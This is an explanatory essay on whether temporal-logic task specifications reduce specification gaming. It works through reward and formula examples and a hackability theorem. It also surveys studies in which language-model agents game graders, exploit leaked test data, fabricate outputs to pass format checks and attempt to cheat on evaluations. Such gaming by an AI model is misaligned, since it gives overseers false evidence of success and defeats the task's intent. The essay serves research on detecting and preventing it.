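# Do formal task specifications reduce specification gaming in practice?

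## Formal task specifications, rewards and specification gaming

A formal task specification is a logical formula that describes a task unambiguously. A short program can check whether a recording of a machine's behavior satisfies the formula, and the answer is always yes or no. Engineers have checked hardware and software against such formulas for decades. More recently, researchers have also used them to set tasks for learning agents, which are programs that learn how to behave by trial and error.

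The usual way to set a task for such an agent is a numerical reward, but agents often find a way to collect the reward without doing the task. This well-documented problem is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. Some researchers expect logical formulas to help, because a precise objective should leave less to exploit. Others expect the problem to persist, because people can still forget requirements or make wrong assumptions when they write a formula. Comparing these views requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and logic.

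### Policies, rewards and traces

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a home robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. At each step the environment is in some state (here, the positions of the robot and the mug). The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. The agent does not know these probabilities in advance, so it must learn from experience.

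A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward, and most algorithms discount rewards that come late: a reward t steps into the run counts for only γ^t of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The score of a policy π is then

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

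where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E stands for the average over all the runs that the policy might produce.

A trace is the sequence of states in one run. Rewards apply to single steps of a trace, whereas a formula is evaluated once over the whole trace.

### How a formula describes a task

The smallest parts of a formula are atomic propositions, statements such as "the robot is on its dock" that are either true or false at each step. A labelling function determines which propositions are true. In a simulator, this function may be a line of code that compares two coordinates, but on a real robot it is more likely to be an image classifier, which sometimes makes mistakes. After labelling, the trace is a list of the propositions true at each step, and nothing else about the run affects whether it satisfies the formula.

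The computer scientist Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic (LTL) into the study of programs in 1977. LTL combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then), and adds operators for time, four of which are relevant here.

| Formula | Name | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| F p | eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | always | p is true now and at every later step |
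| X p | next | p is true at the next step |
| p U q | until | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a warehouse robot that must reach a target location (g) at some point and never hit an obstacle (o). This task is written as F g ∧ G ¬o.

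Runs are partly random, so the same policy may satisfy a formula on one run and violate it on the next. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that one of its runs satisfies the formula, and the aim of training is to maximize it.

In its original form, LTL describes runs that never end. A variant for finite traces, LTLf, suits tasks that stop. In LTLf, F means "at some point before the trace ends". Signal temporal logic, a related logic for real-valued signals such as speed or distance, also yields a number called robustness, the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates the formula. Some designers use robustness as a reward.

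### An office-cleaning robot

Suppose a company buys a robot to keep its office clean during the working day, and gives it this task:

G(mess → F clean) ∧ F docked

The proposition *mess* is true when the robot's vision system detects litter or a spill on the floor, *clean* is true when the system classifies the floor as clean, and *docked* is true when the robot's charging contacts touch the dock. The specification requires that whenever there is a mess, the floor is clean at that step or a later one, and that the robot is on its dock at some step.

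In an example day of five steps, the floor is clean at step 1, has a mess at steps 2 and 3, and is clean again at steps 4 and 5, with the robot docked at step 5. This trace satisfies the formula because a clean floor follows both steps with a mess and the robot reaches its dock. If the robot instead leaves the mess on the floor and drives to its dock, the second half of the formula is true but the first half is false, so the trace violates the formula as a whole.

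A human cleaner would understand what the owner wants without any formula. When someone drops a wrapper or spills coffee, the robot should fairly soon put the wrapper in the bin or wipe up the coffee. It should leave people's papers and belongings where they are, break nothing and keep out of the way of people at work. At the end of the day it should be back on its dock, charging for the next morning.

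### Three ways to state an objective

The most common way to give the robot its objective is a hand-crafted reward. A designer might assign +10 for each piece of litter removed, −1 for each minute that litter lies on the floor, −50 for a collision and +5 for docking. The designer has to choose these weights, which determine the trade-offs. The penalty for one collision equals the reward for removing five pieces of litter, so a policy that knocks into a desk to collect six gains more reward than it loses.

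Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that a reward of this kind both specifies what the agent should accomplish and guides its learning. Either function can fail. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, describes an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly and, to guide it, rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The policy that earned the most reward was to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another case, the goal itself was badly specified. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the block over.

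A designer can also use people's judgements of example behaviour to train a reward model, instead of writing the reward function by hand. This is useful because people can often recognise a good result that they cannot define, but the model also reproduces their mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the human evaluator to be holding it.

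Unlike both, a formula has no weights. Under F g ∧ G ¬o, no number of deliveries makes up for a collision, because a single collision makes the formula false. A formula can also specify the order of events. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of going to a place and then coming back. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express this task, because a step midway should earn a different reward on the way out than on the way back.

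Formulas and rewards also treat delay differently. In a small example from the same tutorial, an agent can follow one of two policies to reach a target. The first reaches it in a single step half the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck permanently. The second sends the agent to a waiting state, from which it reaches the target with a small probability ε at each step, so it eventually arrives with probability 1. The formula "F target" ranks the second policy higher, with a satisfaction probability of 1 against 0.5. A discounted reward for each step at the target can reverse this ranking. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the first policy scores 4.5 and the second about 0.74. Which ranking is better depends on how much the user minds waiting.

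A reinforcement learning agent still needs a numerical reward even when its task is specified as a formula. The simplest is a sparse acceptance reward, which is 1 at the end of the run if the run satisfied the formula and 0 if it did not.

### What counts as specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This definition isn't limited to numerical rewards. They attribute the flipped Lego block and similar cases to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

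In a broad sense, "task specification" also includes the training environment. For example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The faulty part of the specification was an unstated assumption about the simulator's physics.

Surprise alone does not make a solution a case of gaming. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the famous Move 37, that shocked human experts. It was a strong move in a game that the designers wanted the program to win. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves and the flipped block on one spectrum and admit that there is no objective way to tell them apart. Somebody has to know what the designer was after. (Theorists have since given mathematical definitions, which compare the reward in use with a "true" reward that stands for the intention.)

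### How common gaming is in 2026

Most of the recent evidence comes from agents built on large language models, and it shows that specification gaming persists. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test for this question. It had seven agents build predictive models from synthetic tables of data and try to raise a score on a public test set. In one task, every row belonged to an "entity", such as a user or a device, and the number to predict was the sum of a part that an agent could learn from the data, an offset specific to that entity, and noise. The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up the offset. The entities in a hidden test set were new, so the lookup was useless there.

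The agents could have ignored this shortcut and fit the learnable part, but language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs across the three tasks as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%, partly because more than half of its runs logged no experiment. A rule in the prompt against leakage and similar tricks lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

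Reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer, also game their specifications. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under the evaluation function. In one of their eight settings, a model had to complete several small tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty, and the grading script checked only the format of the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the script, then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Every frontier model in the study gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings.

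The same study compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in relative terms, with the largest increases on coding tasks. Part of the increase may reflect greater competence, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to game anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cannot tell whether the training rewarded actual exploits or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

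*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest systems. It put nine agents through ten categories of work and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. In one, the agent had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata pointed to a file with the answer. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less often than current ones, partly because they came across fewer of the planted opportunities. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. Their definition is also wider than DeepMind's because it counts failed attempts to cheat.

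The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also counts attempts to cheat. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model analysed had tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, with no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%.

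The way an evaluation scores cheating can greatly change its result. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither number a robust measurement.

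Some tests give much lower figures. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling such rates into one. This seems right, because tests differ in the opportunities they offer for gaming and in what they count as gaming. Details of the set-up can also affect the rate more than the choice of model does. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its maker's own software to a general-purpose harness (the program that gives a model its tools), its average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. Gaming is therefore common in current systems, but no single figure describes how common it is.

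### Satisfying the formula and doing what its author wanted

The objectives in these tests were scores, test cases, graders and written instructions, and none was a temporal-logic formula. The results show that capable agents find and exploit gaps in an objective, but they don't show whether a formula would have fewer gaps.

To put that question exactly, write φ for the formula and I for the set of traces that its author would accept after seeing everything that happened in the run. A run that violates φ is an ordinary failure (or, if the author would have been happy with it, a sign that φ is too strict). A run that satisfies φ may lie inside I or outside it, and if it lies outside, the agent has gamed the specification. The satisfaction probability of a policy is therefore a sum of two parts:

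P(satisfies φ) = P(satisfies φ and lies in I) + P(satisfies φ and lies outside I)

The second part is the rate of gaming. Training on φ increases the sum of the parts, regardless of how much of it comes from gaming, so a policy can satisfy its formula on every run by gaming it every time.

Nobody can write I down in full, because if the author could, it would be the specification. Researchers who want to measure gaming therefore need another check on what the author meant, such as the hidden test set of Prasad and colleagues or a person who watches the robot. The practical question is whether agents game less when people state a task as a formula than when the same people write a reward for it. A fair comparison also includes how often the agents succeed. An agent that rarely satisfies its formula will rarely game it either, so its low rate of gaming doesn't show that the formula helped.

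## The case that logical specifications reduce gaming

Researchers who prefer logic to hand-crafted rewards mostly work on robots, and several of them cite gaming as a reason. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022), for example, adopts temporal logic for this reason. The case for logic is that a formula has no weights to set wrongly, an agent gains nothing by repeating a rewarded event, the formula means the same thing in a new environment, and software can examine it before training starts.

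Some of these claims are about precision and others are about fidelity. An objective is precise if it has one definite meaning, so that anyone can work out whether a given run meets it. It is faithful if that meaning matches what its author intended. Precision reduces gaming only where it helps people write more faithful objectives.

### No weights to set wrongly

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal without touching two obstacles. They compared logic-based rewards with hand-crafted ones, including one that gave +5 at the goal and −2 inside an obstacle. They object that such hand-crafted rewards have "semantic ambiguity", because the behaviour that scores best depends on the numbers the designer chose.

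A calculation with the same two numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose the run ends at the goal, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent can take either of two routes. The short route takes 4 steps and touches an obstacle at step 2. The safe route takes 12 steps.

Short route: −2 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.9⁴ = −1.62 + 3.28 = 1.66

Safe route: 5 × 0.9¹² = 1.41

The short route hits the obstacle but scores higher, so an agent that learns well will take it. The formula F goal ∧ G ¬obstacle requires the agent to reach the goal and never hit the obstacle, so only the safe route satisfies it, whatever the routes' lengths.

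The designer can also repair the reward by raising the penalty. Any penalty above about 2.31 is enough, and a penalty of 3 lowers the short route's score to 0.85. A reward can therefore express the task in this example, but the designer has to find a suitable penalty. A penalty of 2 looks reasonable, and the designer would learn that it is too low only by calculating the scores or watching the robot collide. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) points out that finding out by trial is expensive on a real robot.

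The formula is faithful here only because its designer wants no collisions, whatever the tradeoff. It treats brushing a curtain and toppling a shelf as the same failure. If the designer would accept brushing the curtain to save an hour, a weight would express that more naturally, and the formula would precisely state the wrong goal. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) make a similar distinction in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. They think rewards work best when every outcome has a value in one common unit, such as time, money or energy, and they doubt that anyone can assign a meaningful value to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

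Weights also tend to return when researchers turn formulas into training signals. Li, Vasile and Belta used robustness (the margin by which a formula is satisfied) as their reward. In an experiment with a real robot, they had to rescale the gripper's position by hand, because it ran from 0 to 100, a different scale from the other measurements, and one part of the formula could have dominated learning. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) attaches an explicit weight to each formula. For CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it gives a weight of 2 to reaching the goal and staying there, and 4 to keeping the pole balanced. The claim that logic has no weights is therefore true of a single formula with a yes-or-no answer, but less true of the methods for training agents on formulas.

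### No gain from repetition

Some agents exploit a reward by triggering the same scoring event repeatedly, like the boat that circled through the green blocks. Li, Vasile and Belta repeat an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a designer rewards an office robot for each mess it cleans up, and the robot learns to make messes first.

The weights suggested earlier for the office-cleaning robot have this flaw. A robot that drops a wrapper and picks it up a minute later loses 1 point and gains 10, and it can repeat this all day. The formula G(mess → F clean) ∧ F docked doesn't reward this, because a day with no messes satisfies it just as well as a day with forty messes that the robot cleaned up.

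Of the four claims, this one bears most directly on fidelity, because hardly any author wants a robot to make work for itself. However, the formula only removes the incentive to drop wrappers and doesn't forbid it. A policy that drops forty a day and clears them all still satisfies the formula, so an author who wants to rule that out has to add a clause.

A designer can get the same protection without writing a logical formula. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes rewards as finite-state machines, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. In the paper's example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to another when the agent picks up the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, it receives a reward of 1 and the run ends. If it steps on a decoration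 at any point, the run ends with no reward. Picking up the coffee repeatedly earns nothing extra, because the agent is rewarded only for the delivery.

Toro Icarte and colleagues mainly claim that agents learn from less experience when they can see this structure. They do not claim that it reduces gaming, and it need not. A reward machine can contain loops, so a designer could just as easily write one that rewards every delivery. The single reward at the end protects the coffee task from gaming. A yes-or-no formula with a sparse acceptance reward has this property automatically, while a designer who writes a reward by hand has to think of it.

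If the designer uses a formula to reward the agent at every step, the total reward no longer depends only on whether the agent completes the task. Adalat and Belardinelli reward every step deliberately, because an agent that receives nothing until the end of a long run learns slowly. Their software bases each step's reward on how well the run has satisfied the formula so far, so the total also depends on how early and for how long the agent scores well.

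### The same meaning in a new environment

Suppose someone moves the furniture in the obstacle example so that the safe route takes 20 steps. Its score falls to 0.61, below the 0.85 that the short route earns with a penalty of 3, so the repaired reward again favors the short route. The designer now has to raise the penalty above 3.3 but can leave the logical formula unchanged.

A cautious designer could have set the penalty at 5 from the start, so that no route touching an obstacle on its way to the goal could score above zero, however long the detour. But Littman and colleagues describe an environment in which no penalty works.

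Their agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state, and it can take one of two routes. The shortcut passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The slippery route usually reaches the goal without entering a bad state, but with probability p the agent slips into one and stays there forever. The shortcut always fails the task and the slippery route succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the slippery route is always the right choice.

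Littman and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.8, the reward for the goal at 1 and the penalty for each step in a bad state at r. An agent that gets stuck pays r + 0.8r + 0.8²r + …, which adds up to 5r. The expected penalty on the slippery route is therefore 5pr, against a certain r on the shortcut. The slippery route also has a lower chance of reaching the goal, which costs it 0.8p. It scores higher only if

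r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p

When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 satisfies this condition. But when p is 0.3, the left-hand side is negative for every positive r, and a larger penalty makes the shortcut compare more favorably. The formula ¬bad U goal avoids this problem because, for every value of p, it gives the shortcut a satisfaction probability of 0 and the slippery route a probability of 1 − p.

Littman and colleagues compare a reward function to a program that should work on every input, where the input is the environment and the output is a policy. By that standard, the penalty is a bad program. They attribute the formula's success to memory. When they convert the formula into a reward, the agent's state includes a record of whether it has entered a bad state. A designer could add the same record by hand and give a reward of 1 at the goal only if the record is clean. The example is therefore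 strong evidence against rewards that depend only on the environment's current state, but much weaker evidence against hand-crafted rewards in general.

A formula that keeps its meaning can still be hard to learn. Suppose the formula is G good, and one action keeps the system in a good state with probability 1 at each step, while another does so with probability 0.999999. Repeated forever, the first action satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. No fixed number of trials can always distinguish such actions, because the difference between their per-step probabilities can be arbitrarily small. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that this is why no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for endless tasks in general without extra information about the environment.

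Littman and colleagues make learning possible by giving each temporal operator a small, constant chance of expiring at every step, so "eventually" means "within a random length of time". This brings back a number that has to suit the environment. If the chance of expiry is 1 in 100 per step, a robot that needs 20 steps to reach its target gets there in time on about 82% of runs, but in a larger building where it needs 500 steps, it succeeds on fewer than 1%. A fixed time limit, which Jothimurugan and colleagues recommend for many practical tasks, also makes learning tractable, but it has to be long enough for the building.

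A formula that means the same thing in every environment also carries any mistake in it to every environment. In one of Littman and colleagues' small grid worlds, the agent must reach a red cell without entering a blue one and then go on to a green cell. Blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. Under the best policy, the agent walks around the wall to reach red and then straight through it to reach green, because the formula bans blue only until the agent reaches red. Littman and colleagues intended this. But someone who wanted the agent to avoid blue throughout could have written the same formula, and nobody would have noticed the error in a layout with no blue cells between red and green.

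### Examination before training

A formula determines which traces satisfy it, regardless of the environment or the learning algorithm. With a weighted reward, a designer can calculate the score of any one trace, but the highest achievable score depends on the environment. Formulas therefore have an advantage before training begins, because software can search for a trace that satisfies a formula, detect that none exists, or find a trace on which two formulas disagree.

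Consider two ways to tell a robot to reach a goal without hitting anything:

F goal ∧ G ¬obstacle

¬obstacle U goal

The two formulas differ, although they look like the same instruction. If the robot reaches the goal and then hits an obstacle on its way out, the run satisfies the second formula but violates the first. A program can quickly produce this run, and the specification's author can then decide which formula expresses the task.

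An example from Li, Vasile and Belta shows why such a check is worth having. In their second simulated task, the arm had to visit a red, a green and a blue goal in that order without going back to any of them. For the red goal, the clause against going back was

G(at red → X G ¬at red)

The formula's English description is "don't revisit goals". Read literally, the formula forbids the arm from being at the red goal at any step after it first gets there. The arm counts as being at a goal whenever it is within 0.2 units of it, so a single visit that lasts two consecutive steps violates the formula. This mismatch makes the formula too strict, so it wouldn't lead to gaming. Anyone who inspects a few traces can discover the mismatch before training.

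A logical formula defines precisely which runs it accepts, and software can show them. But the formula will match the designer's intent more closely only if a person checks those runs and notices any that are unwanted. People can also read the code of a reward function, since, as Toro Icarte and colleagues observe, somebody has to program it. A formula is easier for software to analyse because it is shorter and has a standard meaning. Adalat and Belardinelli also expect temporal logic to make rewards easier to interpret and maintain, but their experiments measure only learning speed and task completion.

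### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to extend this approach from robots to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide quantitative evidence that a system is safe. They think testing alone is inadequate because testers can miss serious failures. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

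Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least to put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 0.37.

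Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in temporal logic and rewards with an upper limit, but exclude rewards that can grow without limit. They want specifications that can be satisfied completely, which would "relieve optimisation pressure". A robot that has cleaned the floor and docked has nothing further to gain, whereas a robot that earns 10 points for each wrapper can always gain more. Some pressure remains when success depends partly on chance, since a policy that succeeds on 98% of runs can still gain the other 2%.

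They list the gap between what people specify and what people intend among the main reasons to worry about advanced AI, and they don't claim that writing a specification formally closes this gap. They also warn that, by Goodhart's law, a measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so when a capable system optimizes for it. A specification for such a system may therefore have to be very accurate.

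Some tasks are harder to specify formally than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything that people might want in every context. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize. One of their examples is software that translates a program into another programming language, where the main requirement is that the two programs do the same thing. Another is a household robot whose "specification" is a few lines of English instructions to clean rooms, organize items and make sure that no human comes to harm.

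Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what a system should optimize for. This is a fair defence, but it shows only that their approach is no worse than most others on this point. Their more promising suggestion is that AI systems could help write specifications by criticizing drafts and finding cases where two candidates differ.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this line of work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directs. One of the programme's aims was a "gatekeeper" AI that would check whether other AI agents are safe to use in areas such as transport and energy. When Bengio joined the programme, t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* described gatekeepers as purely hypothetical and noted that existing formal verification methods worked only on fairly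 small systems.

The projects that followed have narrower aims. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for particular sectors. One team plans to use reinforcement learning to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid, and its work includes writing the safety specifications. According to the announcement, grid operators have not adopted such methods because they lack safety guarantees.

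By January 2026, Dalrymple doubted that the wider effort would succeed in time. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports that he now sees technical work to control and mitigate the downsides as the most realistic path. His doubts are about the schedule, not the value of formal specifications, but they mean evidence about gaming has to come from smaller systems, such as robots, controllers and verified programs.

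## The case that logical specifications move the error elsewhere

On the opposing view, writing an objective in logic doesn't remove its author's mistakes but only changes where they are.

The argument is that a run can satisfy a logical formula without being one that the formula's author would accept. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) treats the formula as the specification itself. Training may then return a policy that produces any run that satisfies the formula, including runs the author would reject. A yes-or-no objective gives these exploits the same score as the runs the author wanted.

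### How much a formula accepts

The office-cleaning robot's formula, G(mess → F clean) ∧ F docked, probably accepts more traces than its owner would guess. Suppose the day has five steps, and at each one the vision system reports either *mess* or *clean* and the robot is either docked or not. Each step then has four possible labels, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible traces. The first half of the formula is true exactly when the vision system reports *clean* at step 5, which allows 16 patterns of mess and clean. The second half is true if the robot docks at least once, which allows 31 docking patterns. So 16 × 31 = 496 traces satisfy the formula, nearly half of the total.

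In 240 of these traces, the robot is away from its dock at the end of the day, although the owner wants it to be charging then. In others, a spill stays on the floor for four steps out of five. The formula doesn't rank any of these traces lower, whereas the hand-crafted reward would at least favour faster cleaning, because it penalises each minute that litter lies on the floor. A single trace can also represent very different days, since throwing away a wrapper and throwing away someone's papers produce the same labels.

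Logic also does not help an author who has misunderstood what the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a fuller description of the Lego task would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These criteria are easy to miss, and someone who writes "eventually the red block's bottom face is high" as a formula has still missed them. The robot arm can satisfy that formula by flipping the block.

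The same problem arises without any learning. In controller synthesis, software builds a controller directly from a formula, and the result is guaranteed to satisfy it. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) considers an arbiter, a controller that gives several clients access to a shared resource. The formula requires that every request eventually gets a grant and that no two clients ever have a grant at once. A controller that ignores requests and gives each client a turn in rotation satisfies this formula. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes another valid controller, which always serves client 1 first when two clients ask at the same time. The synthesis tool introduced this priority without the user requesting it.

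An author can add clauses to rule out unwanted controllers, but Bloem and colleagues warn that such clauses are "easy to forget and difficult to get right". They prefer to add a score that ranks the controllers satisfying the formula. The author must then choose how to score controllers, which brings back a problem much like choosing weights. In their example, a single client must get a grant at the step of its request or the next one. If the score penalizes every grant, the best controller delays, because a late grant can answer two requests. A controller that answers each request immediately does just as well as one that delays if the score penalizes only unnecessary grants.

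Adding detail to a specification is also worthwhile only up to a point. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that an author who has to specify the exact behaviour for every situation might as well program the system directly.

### Skalse and colleagues' theorem

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when someone can safely optimize a proxy, a reward that stands in for what they really want. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

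J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is the expected total reward. Moving from π′ to π would then improve the proxy score and make the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's policy is deterministic, since a higher proxy score never means fewer clean rooms.

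But suppose the robot can also act at random. One policy cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. Another always cleans the attic and kitchen. The first scores higher on the proxy, 1.2 to 1, but cleans only 1.2 rooms on average, while the second cleans 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A proxy that is unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) must rank them in the same order as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

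### Applying the theorem to a formula

The theorem covers rewards that depend on the current state and action, whereas a formula applies to a whole trace. To bring a formula within its scope, fix the length of the run and let the state include everything that has happened so far. There are still finitely many states, and the final one now determines both whether the run satisfied the formula φ and whether it lies in I. (A shorter record is enough for φ alone. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) keeps only the part of the formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy.)

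Next, define two rewards for the final step. The proxy is 1 if the run satisfied φ and 0 if it did not, and the true reward is 1 if the run lies in I and 0 if it does not. The expected value of a reward that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, which is how *SpecRLBench* (2026) defines satisfaction probability. The two scores are therefore

J_proxy(π) = P(satisfies φ) and J_true(π) = P(lies in I)

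A discount factor would shrink both scores in the same proportion, so it would not change either ranking of the policies. By the theorem, φ is unhackable only if both probabilities rank all policies in the same order.

An argument that Skalse and colleagues use for policies with memory shows why this is so demanding. Suppose we score each policy by the share of its runs that satisfy the formula and by the share the author would accept. The best policy does the task properly on every run and scores 1 on both measures, while the worst always fails and scores 0 on both. A third policy games the formula, satisfying it on 90% of runs when the author would accept only 60%. A fourth tosses a weighted coin at the start of each run, does the task properly with probability 0.75 and otherwise fails, so it scores 0.75 on both measures. The gaming policy scores higher than the coin-tossing policy on the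 formula (0.9 against 0.75) but lower on what the author would accept (0.6 against 0.75).

Whenever a policy's two probabilities differ, a coin weighted halfway between them produces a reversal like this. In this setting, a formula is therefore unhackable only if every possible policy satisfies it exactly as often as the author would accept the result. If the formula accepts every run that the author would, a single exploit that the agent has any chance of reaching makes the formula hackable.

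### From possible gaming to actual gaming

We can't predict from the theorem how often agents will game a formula. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because training may never come near an exploit. Their definition also includes harmless cases. A proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no agent is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the definition as "clearly too restrictive".

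The theorem also applies to hand-crafted rewards, so it gives no reason to prefer them to formulas. It does rule out the hope that a slightly wrong formula can be safe however strongly an agent optimizes for it.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study how gaming can grow during training. They analyse language models that receive a reward of 1 when an automatic check accepts their answer and 0 when it doesn't, much like a sparse acceptance reward. They assume the check never rejects a correct answer but sometimes accepts a wrong one.

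The average reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls. Suppose the check accepts 50% of answers early in training and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. Later, it accepts 60%, but two-fifths of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, while the share of correct answers has fallen to 36%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record can reliably detect this. The record contains the questions, the answers and the results of the check, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness. The same reasoning applies to an agent trained on a formula.

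### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing a reward to drafting a contract. A complete contract would specify what happens in every circumstance, but real contracts rarely do. The paper's example is a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

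Contracts have gaps because the parties cannot foresee everything, careful drafting takes time and money, and a court cannot verify every relevant fact. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their paper is about rewards, but the same reasons apply to logical formulas. An author can forget a clause in a formula as easily as a penalty in a reward, and a formula can refer only to what its labelling function detects.

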